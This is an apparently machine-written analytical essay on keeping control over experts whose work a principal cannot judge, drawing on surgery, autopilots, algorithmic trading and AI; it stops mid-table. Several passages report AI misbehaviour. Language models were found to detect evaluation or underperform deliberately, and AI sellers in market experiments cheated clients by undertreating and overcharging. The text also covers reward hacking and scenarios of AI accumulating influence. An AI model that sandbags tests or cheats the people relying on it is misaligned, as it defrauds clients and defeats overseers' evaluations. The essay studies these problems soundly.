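# Keeping control over experts whose work you cannot judge: evidence from surgery, autopilots, algorithmic trading and AI

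## What control means when you cannot judge the work

People have long handed important tasks to others who know more than they do. A patient relies on a surgeon, a car owner on a mechanic, an airline passenger on a flight crew. Several disciplines have studied how people can keep some control of the tasks they hand over. Economists treat this as a principal-agent problem, in which a principal delegates to an agent who has better information and perhaps other aims. Engineers study how operators supervise automatic systems, and lawmakers now write about "human oversight" of AI. Here, "expert" means whoever or whatever does the delegated work, including an autopilot or an AI model.

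A patient is formally in charge of the surgeon. Under *Decision making and consent*, guidance from the UK's medical regulator, the GMC, doctors must satisfy themselves that they have the patient's consent, or some other valid authority, before treatment. The legal reason is that touching a person without permission is battery (Royal College of Surgeons of England, 2016). The patient can therefore forbid the operation, but usually cannot tell whether it was the right one or whether the surgeon did it well.

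An airline pilot is in charge of an autopilot. The US rule *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR) makes the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may depart from the other flight rules in the same part of the code.

The managers of a trading firm are in charge of its algorithms. The UK's rules for algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, require senior management to designate someone to authorise each algorithm before it trades. They also require compliance staff to have "at least a general understanding" of how the algorithms work. The Bank of England's supervisory arm expects a firm's management body to understand its algorithmic trading and the main risk controls (PRA, 2018). But when the FCA, the UK's markets regulator, examined ten trading firms for its *Multi-firm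 review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), it found that compliance staff at some of them knew too little about the technology to challenge how the algorithms traded. Some firms that bought algorithms from outside did not understand well how the vendor had developed them. The FCA doesn't say how many firms had either problem.

A lay principal is a person or body that delegates a task and cannot judge by inspection whether the expert did it well. Patients are lay principals, and a trading firm's managers often are too. Pilots supervising an autopilot are not, because they can fly the aircraft themselves and know what a wrong turn looks like on the instruments. Evidence from cockpits therefore shows how well a competent supervisor watches a machine, and the problems found there are mostly lapses of attention and fading skills. This evidence does not apply directly to patients, who would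 miss many surgical errors even with perfect attention. If anything, it overestimates how well lay people can supervise, since where trained pilots miss failures, lay people watching an equally opaque system will presumably do no better.

Experts' greater knowledge also gives them power over the people who rely on them. The sociologist Eliot Freidson made this point about medicine in 1960, after interviewing patients. According to Becker's *The Lay Referral System*, Freidson traced doctors' power over patients to a near-monopoly on knowledge about disease and its treatment.

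### Services whose quality stays hidden

Economists sort goods by when the buyer learns their quality. The older categories go back to Phillip Nelson in 1970, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer give everyday examples of them in *The Economics of Credence Goods*. Buyers already know what petrol is and where to get it, they can inspect clothes before paying, and they learn a wine's quality by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added the credence good, a service whose buyer cannot tell, even afterwards, whether it was the one needed.

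Undertreatment, which means providing less than a problem requires, tends to be easier for customers to detect than overtreatment, which means providing more. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) uses the example of a car that has broken down. After the repair, the owner can see whether the car runs. If it does, the owner is satisfied but still can't tell whether the mechanic needed to replace the engine or could have adjusted it in ten minutes. In medicine, even undertreatment is hard to detect, because some patients recover without treatment and others fail to recover after the right treatment.

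Some evidence suggests that patients are worse off for lacking medical knowledge. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study, reported by Winand Emons in 1997, in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. This is what we would expect if surgeons operate too readily on people who cannot challenge their advice, but it isn't proof, because doctors' families may be healthier or may dislike surgery for other reasons.

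### Error, incompetence and divergent interest

An expert can fail the principal in three ways. The first is honest error, as when a good surgeon misreads a scan. The second is lack of skill, as when a poor surgeon botches an operation that most colleagues would have managed. The third is divergent interest, as when a surgeon recommends an operation because it pays. The patient sees only a bad result or an unexplained bill, and often cannot tell which kind of failure caused it.

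The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of failure can be useless or harmful against another. Changing how surgeons are paid may remove the motive to operate needlessly, but it doesn't help a surgeon who misreads a scan despite trying hard to get it right. Dismissing that surgeon after a single mistake could mean hiring a worse one. The economic literature on credence goods deals mostly with experts whose interests differ from their clients', and with the payment terms that make fraud profitable. In a footnote, Dulleck and Kerschbamer set aside differences in ability and hidden effort in diagnosis because these problems are less specific to such markets. They don't claim that the problems matter less, but the omission means their results should be read as results about fraud.

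"Interest" may be the wrong word for AI systems. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, write instead of misalignment and drift, meaning that the system may have acquired dispositions that depart from what the principal wants, without pursuing an interest of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, likewise think that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a system exploits loopholes in the measure its designers trained it on and scores well while defeating the purpose. The effect on the person relying on the work is much the same as with a self-interested surgeon, because the system works towards something other than what the person asked for.

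### Effective and nominal control

A principal has effective control over an expert if a step the principal takes, such as a review or approval, would change the outcome when the expert is wrong or acts out of self-interest. If the outcome would be the same without that step, the control is nominal, even if the principal signs off on every decision. For example, a manager who approves every algorithm the developers submit, and would approve a faulty one just as readily, has nominal control.

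Writers on AI have reached a similar view. In its analysis of the EU's AI Act, *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) points out that having to click "approve" on every decision does not make a person an overseer if they do so without judgement. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for review by people who lack the practical capacity to exercise independent judgement.

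It is tempting to blame nominal control on laziness. A model by Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, shows why a sensible principal may end up there anyway. They distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. A subordinate looks for a project and recommends one, and the principal may overrule the recommendation. She also chooses how hard to study the options herself. With probability E she learns what every project would yield, and otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate learns the same with probability e. Her own favourite project is worth B to her. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their aims agree. Her expected payoff is

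E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of studying. The first term covers the cases in which she knows enough to choose for herself. In the second she is ignorant and accepts whatever an informed subordinate proposes. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in the model she is right to do it, because an alternative picked blindly could be far worse.

By the same formula, the benefit of checking slightly more is (1 − eα)B per unit of E, before subtracting the effort of study. If the subordinate is informed 90% of the time and α is 0.9, that comes to 0.19B. If both figures are 0.5, it is 0.75B. The better and more loyal the expert, the less reason the principal has to check, so her real authority shrinks even if nobody is careless. People who watch reliable machines also check less, a habit psychologists call automation complacency. A principal with too many decisions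 under her also loses real authority, because she has little time to learn about each one and endorses many projects she would have rejected if she had studied them.

Two assumptions limit how useful the model is to a patient or a manager. The subordinate either knows everything or knows nothing, and one who knows nothing admits it. The model therefore leaves out experts who are confident and mistaken, and rubber-stamping their work does more harm than the formula implies. Giving up some control also has a benefit in the model, because subordinates who expect their superior to overrule them put less effort into finding good projects. That seems right, and it means that more checking is not always better.

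The test for effective control does not account for mistaken interventions. A patient who refused every operation would pass, because they would stop every unnecessary one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, counts oversight as effective when it reduces the occurrence and severity of harms, including the risks that human intervention introduces. Any estimate of how often a principal would catch errors therefore needs to come with an estimate of how often the principal would overrule an expert who was right.

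A control step can do more than catch errors. Consent protects a patient's right to decide even if the patient never spots a mistake. A check can also lead a surgeon who expects hard questions to prepare more carefully, but only if the surgeon believes the questions might expose something.

### Noticing, acting, and acting in time

For a principal's step to change the outcome, three things have to happen. The principal notices the error, acts on it, and acts while the action can still help. In probabilities:

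chance of changing the outcome = chance of noticing × chance of acting once the error is noticed × chance that the action comes in time.

The second and third figures are each conditional on the earlier links, so the figures can be multiplied even when the links depend on one another. The numbers below are illustrative, and no study measured them.

| Notices the error | Acts on it | In time | Errors stopped |
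|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.315 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.021 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.0315 |

The first row describes a principal who looks fairly competent at each stage but still lets through 79% of the expert's errors. In the second row, the principal is better at noticing errors and stops about ten more in every hundred. In the last two rows, the principal almost always acts too late, so the same improvement in noticing stops only about one more. The product can never exceed its smallest factor. A firm whose algorithm can do its damage within a second therefore gains little from training staff to read the screens better and much more from slowing the algorithm down.

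Control fails at different steps in surgery, flying and trading. A patient under general anaesthetic can neither notice a problem nor act on it, so the patient has control only before and after the operation. A pilot has full authority to act and is trained to notice problems, but may have very little time. Trading managers also have the authority to act, but they depend on alerts and other people's knowledge to use it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve the word "control" for measures taken before or during operation, and call after-the-fact review "oversight". The same steps apply to both, because a review that comes too late for one patient may be in time for the next. Manheim and Homewood consider the ability to detect failures the fundamental requirement of oversight, and warn that some systems include a human merely "to check a box".

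Regulators have written rules for each link without using this vocabulary. RTS 6 calls for risk and compliance staff with enough knowledge and skill to follow up automatic alerts, and enough authority to challenge the traders. Monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the event, and the firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once. The PRA also wants firms to assess how quickly their kill switches take effect. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the UK data regulator (the ICO), treats as critical whether a person can influence a decision before it applies and has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. The ICO's later draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), calls for a trained reviewer who weighs the relevant data, can alter the outcome, and comes in while the decision can still change, according to a summary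 by the law firm Burges Salmon, *Automated decision making*.

Knowledge and authority do not guarantee that anyone acts. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four requirements for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and its situation), self-control and fitting intentions. The last two affect whether someone who knows about a problem and has the authority to stop it does so. A compliance officer may see the problem, have the power to stop trading, and still let it run because she is exhausted or because her bonus depends on it. Written duties do not show how often that happens, which is a good reason to follow the recommendation in *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* that organisations explicitly test reviewing power instead of merely claiming to have a human in the loop.

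### Why the question now arises for AI

AI is turning many more people into lay principals. Someone with no legal or programming experience can have a model write a contract or program that she could not have written and cannot check. How much this matters depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues note that some results, such as formal mathematical proofs, can be checked automatically, so the person delegating needs little trust in whoever produced them. Open-ended research needs either a trusted delegate or expensive, labour-intensive oversight. AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, add a problem of volume. Baum and colleagues imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of messages an hour. If its owner approves each reply, she loses most of the benefit of delegating, and if she reviews only the general pattern, she may notice a harm only after it has built up.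 They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must hand a matter back to her.

AI systems can be tested more extensively than human experts before anyone relies on them. A model can work through thousands of cases with known answers, whereas no surgeon will perform the same operation a thousand times for an examiner. Trading firms already run their algorithms through simulated markets, including replays of past periods of stress. Such tests help people who lack the expertise to judge the work, because they can count right answers without knowing how to produce them. But a test result applies only to the version tested, since an update may change the system's behaviour. Tomašev and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately underperformed, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary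 use.

The other difference, which favours the human expert, is that a surgeon who harms patients can lose a licence and face a claim for damages. An AI system has no licence or money to lose, so responsibility has to rest with a person or company. RTS 6 does this by keeping a trading firm fully responsible for its obligations when it buys software from a supplier. Baum and colleagues add that an AI agent has not had the professional training and socialisation through which human subordinates learn what a principal cares about, and that incentives designed for people with their own interests do not transfer to it. Fines and lawsuits can change how an AI system behaves only by changing what its developer or the firm using it decides to do.

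## Setting the terms: payment, liability and who makes the diagnosis

A client who cannot judge an expert's work may still have a say in how the expert earns money from it. Someone who knows nothing about engines can ask for a fixed price, insist on a guarantee, or take the car to one garage for the diagnosis and another for the repair. These terms address fraud, not honest mistakes or lack of skill. Economists have worked out which terms should keep a self-interested expert honest, and experiments with students, online participants and AI models have tested whether those terms work.

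### Prices that remove the reason to lie

In the model of Dulleck and Kerschbamer, a client has either a minor or a major problem and does not know which. Suppose both are equally likely and solving the problem is worth 100 to the client. A minor repair costs the expert 20 and fixes only minor problems. A major repair costs 60 and fixes both kinds. The expert posts a price for each repair, and the client decides whether to enter the market. The expert then diagnoses the problem, does one of the repairs and sends the bill. Anyone who stays out gets 16.

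With no safeguards, the expert earns most by always doing the minor repair and overcharging, that is, billing for the major one. This repair has a one-in-two chance of working, so it is worth 50 to the client on average. Staying home is worth 16, so a client who expects this behavior will pay at most 34. After the cost of the repair, the expert would keep 14, which is less than the 16 from not trading. No price suits both sides, so they don't trade, even though an honest expert would have created an average surplus of 60.

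Now suppose the client can verify which repair the expert did, though not whether the car needed it. The expert can no longer do one repair and bill for the other, so his choice between them depends on each repair's margin, its price minus its cost.

| Prices (minor / major) | Expert's margins | What a self-interested expert does |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 90 | 30 / 30 | Has no reason to prefer either repair |
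| 50 / 110 | 30 / 50 | Major repair for everyone |
| 60 / 80 | 40 / 20 | Minor repair for everyone |

An expert who charges 50 and 90 for the two repairs makes 30 whichever one the car needs, and the client can expect to gain 30 as well. If the prices are 50 and 110, every client pays 110 for a repair worth 100. If they are 60 and 80, half the clients pay 60 for a repair that doesn't work. A client who understands this will avoid the last two experts, and in the model competition or self-interest leads experts to set prices with equal margins.

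Liability here means that the expert must solve the problem, and it works through a different price. If the expert is liable but the client can't verify which repair was done, the expert will bill everyone for the major repair. Clients therefore look only at that price, which is in effect the price of any repair. If it is 80, the expert makes 60 on a minor repair and 20 on a major one. A needless major repair would cost the expert another 40 and bring in no extra money, so the expert does the minor repair whenever it is enough. The client gains 20 for certain. Without liability, an expert paid the same price would have an incentive to do the minor repair every time.

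Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, list what these results require. All clients must be equally likely to have a major problem and must value a solution equally. After hearing the diagnosis, the client must accept the repair, and the expert must carry it out at the posted price. Either liability or verifiability must hold. The basic model also assumes that diagnosis is free and always correct, and that an expert who gains nothing by lying tells the truth.

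The expert's commitment to the posted price matters because competition may push the single price down to 50. The expert then makes 30 on each minor repair, loses 10 on each major one, and would like to turn the major ones away. A surgeon on a flat fee per patient has the same temptation to refuse hard cases. Equal margins also require clients to know the expert's costs, or they can't tell that the margins are equal. Patients rarely know what an operation costs a hospital. An insurer or health ministry that sets fees may know, and has some reason to care about margins. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite evidence that the share of caesarean births responds to the gap between the fees for caesarean and natural births.

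### The experiment with 936 students

Dulleck and Kerschbamer tested the model with Matthias Sutter in an experiment published in 2011. They had 936 students trade for real money over sixteen rounds, in groups of four sellers and four clients. The probabilities were the same as in the example above, and the costs and values were a tenth as large; the amounts below use the example's scale. Sixteen versions of the market covered every combination of four features: liability, verifiability, reputation (clients could recognise sellers they had dealt with before) and competition (clients could choose among the four sellers instead of meeting one at random). In the basic market, theory predicted that liability or verifiability alone would produce full efficiency.

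These were the results without reputation. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved, counting only gains beyond what its members would have had by staying out.

| Safeguard | Trade, one seller | Efficiency, one seller | Undertreatment, one seller | Trade, competition | Efficiency, competition | Undertreatment, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 45% | 18% | 53% | 73% | 13% | 73% |
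| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% | 88% | 34% | 53% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | ruled out | 99% | 92% | ruled out |
| Both | 82% | 81% | ruled out | 98% | 88% | ruled out |

Liability made a very large difference, while verifiability made none when each client faced a single seller. Under competition verifiability looks more useful, with efficiency at 34% with it and 13% without, but 34% is still far below anything achieved with liability. Verifiability depends on sellers posting equal margins, but only about 4% of their price pairs had them, and about 95% made undertreatment more profitable. The most common pair was 60 and 80, which would split the gains evenly if the seller were honest.

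Competition lowered prices by about 20 and brought in more clients. It had no overall effect on how common undertreatment was. Where neither safeguard held, undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, but the difference was not statistically significant. With liability in place, competition more than doubled clients' earnings, but it pushed sellers' earnings below what they would have had by staying out of the market, so real sellers might not have accepted these prices for long.

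Reputation helped clients surprisingly little. Without safeguards or competition, letting clients recognise sellers raised trade from 45% to 63% and cut overcharging from 88% to 62%. Undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%, so clients became more trusting without getting better repairs. Each client knew only their own history with a seller, and a seller who always did the minor repair would still satisfy half of them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer contrast this with earlier experiments in which buyers always detected cheating and reputation had a large effect. The weak effect here is discouraging for a lay principal, whose only evidence about an expert is often good personal experience.

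Sellers also differed much more than the theory predicted. With no safeguards and no competition, 27% of them gave every client the right repair in all sixteen rounds, while 13 of the 48 always did the cheap repair and charged the high price. Clients learned slowly, trading in the next round 57% of the time after an adequate repair and 32% of the time after an inadequate one. When sellers were not liable, clients earned less on average than if they had never traded.

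### Why liability works whatever the seller's motives

The theory assumes that all sellers are selfish, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer think this is why it overrated verifiability. At prices of 40 and 80, the expert earns a margin of 20 on either repair. If a client with a minor problem gets the minor repair, the client gains 60 and the expert 20. If the expert does the major repair instead, both gain 20. A seller who resents earning less than the client can therefore equalize their gains by overtreating, without losing any money. Sellers in the experiment overtreated in 38% of cases at these prices. Equal margins remove the selfish reason to cheat, but any other motive, including envy or spite, can then determine which repair the seller chooses.

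Liability leaves much less room for this. The seller cannot undertreat, and neither a greedy nor a spiteful seller has a reason to overtreat, because overtreatment costs the seller 40 and doesn't hurt the client, who can get the same bill either way. The seller can still choose whether to bill a minor repair at the lower or the higher price, but that only moves money between the two without wasting any. Some kinder sellers presumably chose the lower price, since the overcharging rate under liability was 75% instead of the predicted 100%.

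This explanation came after the results. In a 2009 working paper on the same experiment, Dulleck and Kerschbamer had instead assumed that sellers dislike mistreating and overcharging people. The published version also suggests, more simply, that clients stay in markets with liability because they are protected from outright losses and don't experience the one kind of fraud they could detect. We can't tell from the data which of these explanations mattered most, but the argument for liability doesn't depend on the answer, because it requires only that sellers' motives vary. Liability is therefore the most promising of the four terms when nobody can tell what motivates the expert.

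### When good work ends badly

The experiment imposed liability by making it impossible for sellers to choose the minor repair for a major problem, so nobody had to sue. The results therefore show what happens when every inadequate repair is prevented, which a legal right to damages usually does not achieve.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that strict liability is hard to impose. A court must be able to establish the outcome, and a patient cannot easily prove that pain persists. The outcome may also depend on the patient, who can neglect the exercises after a knee operation and then blame the surgeon.

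Uncertain diagnosis causes another problem, because an expert who fears a claim may overtreat to be safe. Suppose the repair costs are the same as before, 20 for a minor repair and 60 for a major one, and a problem that looks minor has a 10% chance of being major. If a failed repair costs the expert 100 in damages, the minor repair has an expected cost of 20 + 10 = 30, well below the 60 for a major repair. If the failure costs 500, counting legal fees and a damaged reputation, the minor repair has an expected cost of 70, and the expert does better to give everyone the major one, though nine in ten don't need it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer suggest this as one reason why overtreatment, which was rare in their experiment, is such a problem in medicine.

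Some operations also fail however well the surgeon performs them. If surgeons had to compensate every patient who did badly, they would have to set fees high enough to cover bad luck, and the sickest patients would have trouble finding anyone to operate. Under negligence law, surgeons are therefore liable for failing to take reasonable care, rather than for a patient's failure to recover. But judging whether they took reasonable care requires medical knowledge, so the patient again depends on an expert. Liability is strongest where the client can tell whether the problem is gone, as when a mechanic repairs a car that wouldn't start.

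### Who makes the diagnosis, and who pays

An expert who both diagnoses and treats can create paid work by giving a false diagnosis. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe two studies in which this seems to have happened. Baker (2010) used data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and found that doctors who weren't radiologists ordered many more MRI scans once they had acquired scanners and could bill for the scans themselves. Iizuka (2007) studied Japan, where many doctors sell the drugs they prescribe, and found that the mark-ups influenced what they prescribed. The scanner result is only suggestive, because doctors who expect to need many scans have more reason to buy a scanner.

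The obvious remedy for overtreatment is to have one expert make the diagnosis and another carry out the treatment, but this may reduce the quality of care. A doctor may learn something from making the diagnosis that helps with the treatment, and a diagnostician on a flat fee gains nothing from looking harder. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a study of coronary artery disease by Afendulis and Kessler (2007) in which combining diagnosis and treatment raised costs but, under some conditions, also led to better health.

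Separating diagnosis from treatment also fails if the seller of the treatment pays the person who recommends it. Financial advisers often don't make the products they recommend, but many earn commissions on them. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report an undercover study by Anagol and colleagues (2017) of life insurance agents in India. The agents commonly recommended whatever raised their commission, and as few as 5% of their recommendations were suitable. A client who wants an independent diagnosis has to ask whether the diagnostician does the repair and also who pays the diagnostician.

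Cheating gets worse when somebody else pays the client's bill. In a field experiment by Kerschbamer and colleagues (2016), also described in the review, customers took computers to Austrian repair shops, and some mentioned that an insurer would cover the cost. The shops cheated these customers more, mostly by billing for time they hadn't worked and sometimes by replacing parts that were fine. An insured customer has little reason to object to a high bill, and the insurer has a reason but never sees the computer. Similarly, when a company buys expert services, the manager who deals with the expert may not be the one whose budget pays for the work.

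### The same market with AI experts

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet play the seller in this game. The study used the costs and values of the 2011 experiment, with four competing sellers but only one round. About 300 human clients chose among human sellers, and about 600 others chose among AI sellers. Erlei instructed the AI to maximise the earnings of the human it played for.

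With no safeguards, 66% of clients approached a human seller but only 44% to 50% approached an AI one, depending on what data the AI had received. Their caution was justified, because the AI always did the cheap repair and charged the high price, whereas roughly 70% of human sellers were honest with everyone. Groups achieved 61% of the maximum possible income with human sellers and 37% or 38% with AI sellers. (This measure includes what people earn by staying out, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table above.) Under liability, clients approached human and AI sellers at nearly the same rate, 77% to 78%, and groups achieved 83% or 84% of the maximum.

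Prices alone may not keep an AI expert honest. When Erlei gave the AI data from the human market and made its repairs verifiable, the AI posted prices of 40 and 80, which gave it equal margins on the two repairs. Clients took this as a good sign and came as often as they did to human sellers. The AI then gave all of them the minor repair, although this earned it nothing extra. The assumption that an expert with nothing to gain will be honest, already doubtful for people, failed here.

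Erlei also tested a remedy that has no real counterpart for human experts. Human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI and choose its objective, such as maximising the seller's income or the combined income of seller and client. Most delegated, and a small majority of those chose an objective that gave some weight to the client's interests. When clients could see the objective, 80% approached a seller, against 66% when they couldn't, and efficiency rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when there was no other safeguard. The share of clients choosing a purely self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%.

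This is impressive for such a light requirement, but the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosure was true. Outside the laboratory, a company's statement about its AI's objective would be another claim that a lay client can't check, and training may have given the AI tendencies that the stated objective doesn't mention. The sellers also didn't know that clients might see what they had chosen. When Erlei fixed the AI's objective as the seller's income and gave clients no other protection, sellers earned most if that objective stayed hidden, so voluntary disclosure seems unlikely to be enough.

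Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used AI models as both sellers and clients. They ran 600 one-round markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, then other markets that lasted sixteen rounds. In the one-round markets without safeguards, AI clients avoided all sellers except those instructed to maximise the joint income of seller and client, who set prices so low that almost all clients took part. With liability, all clients took part, whatever the sellers' instructions. Over sixteen rounds, competition drove prices down and almost all clients eventually took part even without liability, but sellers kept cheating unless their instructions told them to consider the client. The AI clients looked at how low the prices were and ignored which repair those prices made more profitable for the seller.

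The AI sellers' behaviour depended almost entirely on one sentence of instructions. In the sixteen-round markets with competition and no other feature, sellers with no stated objective undertreated nearly 100% of clients with major problems, while the students in 2011 undertreated 73%. Sellers told to care only about fairness undertreated 2%, and those told to maximise joint income undertreated 6%. Reputation had inconsistent effects. Letting clients recognise sellers raised clients' earnings by almost 80% when the sellers had no stated objective, but cut them by about two thirds when the sellers were explicitly self-interested, leaving clients with roughly half of what they would have had by never trading.

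Developers have since replaced both AI models, and telling a model to play a participant in an economic game may make it more ruthless than it is in ordinary work. The liability result still agrees with the human experiments, including those with quite different participants. As in 2011, liability was a restriction written into the game, so the AI could not break it. In practice a person or company would have to bear the liability, and *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) analyses the legal problems this raises when people delegate tasks to AI agents. A rule that stops the AI from delivering inadequate work would be closer to what these experiments tested than a right to sue its developer would.

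### Does a more capable expert make the problem worse?

These markets can't tell us what happens as the expert becomes still more capable, because in all of them the expert already knows exactly what is wrong and the client knows nothing. Economists and AI researchers have argued about this question. The dispute began with a scenario from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who feared that AI systems would become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profit or few complaints, while people gradually lost the ability to steer AI towards what they actually want.

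The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that this conflicts with what economists know about delegation. He reads Christiano as predicting enormous agency rents, the extra gains an agent makes because the principal can't see everything the agent knows and does. Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate with one another. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Most of their models already assume perfectly rational agents and usually find modest losses. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who must hire people to run the kingdom, where it is far from obvious that the child would do better with stupider ministers.

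Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, concluded that the models are of little use for studying agents more capable than their principals. The models normally pair a perfectly rational agent with a perfectly rational principal, so there is no gap in ability to study. After an extensive search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The models also tend to assume that courts will enforce the contract, and small changes in assumptions can reverse their conclusions.

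Their most telling objection is that nearly all the models assume the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if she can't see which one the agent takes. A very capable agent may think of something that never occurred to her. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that it is easy to write down a model in which a principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action, and that economists may neglect such models because the result follows so directly. The absence of such disasters from the literature is therefore weak evidence that they won't happen.

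Carlier and Davidson argue that Christiano's scenario never needed unusually large rents, though they don't conclude that he was right. AI systems could accumulate ordinary rents and use the resulting influence later, a possibility that models of delegation don't cover. They think these models could still help to estimate the size of the rents. Harder monitoring and more complex tasks would raise them, while competition among AI systems, which are easy to copy, would lower them. Legal scholars have been more optimistic about borrowing from this field. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) regards the economics of delegation and the law of agency as robust frameworks for many of the problems AI agents pose.

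Much of the disagreement is over Hanson's phrase "all else equal". Hanson lists hidden information and hidden actions among the things that make delegation harder, and a wider gap in ability will often increase both. The young monarch may well gain from a cleverer minister if she can see whether the harvest came in and the border held, but she is in more danger if the minister also writes the reports on the harvest. By the same reasoning, liability should remain effective with a more capable expert as long as the client can tell whether the problem is solved, and become less effective once the expert can make an unsolved problem look solved.

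## Choosing the expert: what a track record can and cannot show

Payment terms and liability do little for a patient whose surgeon is honest but bad at the operation. That patient would have been better off choosing someone else. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* what evidence could give a novice good reason to trust one expert over another, if the novice lacks the time or ability to become an expert.

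### What a layperson can go by

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by their peers (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who usually can't judge the premises or how well they support the conclusion. But the novice can still follow a debate, and if one expert answers every objection while the other never does, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman is warier of quick and smooth delivery, which a well-coached witness can also produce. Fluency is an even worse guide to AI language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

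Credentials rest on the judgement of other experts. A medical degree means that established doctors were satisfied with the candidate, so it is about as reliable as the field's own knowledge. Goldman mentions Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health professions, which found their expertise very doubtful despite their credentials. Agreement among experts has a similar weakness, since ten experts who copied their opinion from an eleventh add no further evidence for it.

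Conflicts of interest are often easier for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits and 5% of those funded by drug companies. Some of that gap may come from companies choosing to fund studies of their more promising drugs. If all the experts in a field share a bias, the novice has no unbiased expert to compare them with.

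Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best source of evidence about experts. A novice may be unable to judge an expert's answer when it is given but able to check it easily later. Few people can work out whether Santa Fe will see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Similarly, the owner of a broken air conditioner can see whether a repair has worked. Many of these questions also have a huge number of possible answers, so an expert who keeps getting them right is unlikely to be guessing. Once a few experts have proved themselves this way, a novice has some reason to trust the people they train and recommend. Credentials and peer judgement therefore get part of their value from somebody's track record.

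Goldman admits that novices can only occasionally find out an expert's record. A juror, for example, can't investigate the two expert witnesses in a trial. The outcome also has to become visible eventually, and with credence goods it often doesn't. A surgeon's death rate doesn't show how many of the patients needed surgery. Operating needlessly may even lower the rate, since healthier patients are more likely to survive.

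Records also depend on which cases an expert accepts. Huang, in *Track Records*, points out that a top scientist who tackles only very hard questions will have a worse record than a less able one who also takes easier questions. Her main result comes from a simulated community in which everyone's record is public and correct. Members estimate a coin's bias from their own tosses and from the opinions of those who have predicted best so far. Because they settle too early on a few people's views, they end up less accurate, and worse at recognising who is accurate, than members who rank one another but ignore one another's opinions. It is unclear how often this happens in real professions, but it is a reason not to treat fame among experts as a substitute for results.

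### What 55 operations can reveal

Surgery ought to suit track records well, because death is unmistakable and a national register records it whatever the surgeon writes in the notes. England's National Health Service began publishing death rates for named surgeons in June 2013. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) calculated how likely such figures were to identify a surgeon whose patients really did die too often, using UK death rates and caseloads for six kinds of operation between 2010 and 2014.

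For colon cancer surgery, the national death rate within 90 days was 3%, and the median surgeon had 55 recorded cases over three years. Suppose a dangerous surgeon's rate is three times as high, at 9%. The expected numbers of deaths are

average surgeon: 55 × 0.03 = 1.65

dangerous surgeon: 55 × 0.09 = 4.95.

Luck affects both death counts, so the gap between them is less clear than it looks. About one dangerous surgeon in four will have three deaths or fewer, and about one average surgeon in twelve will have four or more.

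Harrison and colleagues count a surgeon as detected if the death rate is above a 95% control limit, the upper edge of the range where chance would normally put an average surgeon. For 55 operations, their formula sets this limit at roughly 11%, so it takes seven deaths to exceed it. A surgeon with a true death rate of 9% has only about a 20% chance of being detected, which is the check's statistical power. Raising that to 90% would take more than 200 cases, or about eleven years for the median surgeon. By then we would expect 18 deaths instead of 6.

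Part of the trouble is where the line is. The binomial distribution gives these figures for a surgeon with 55 cases:

| Deaths needed to flag a surgeon | Chance of flagging an average surgeon (3%) | Chance of flagging a dangerous surgeon (9%) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 0.1% | 22% |
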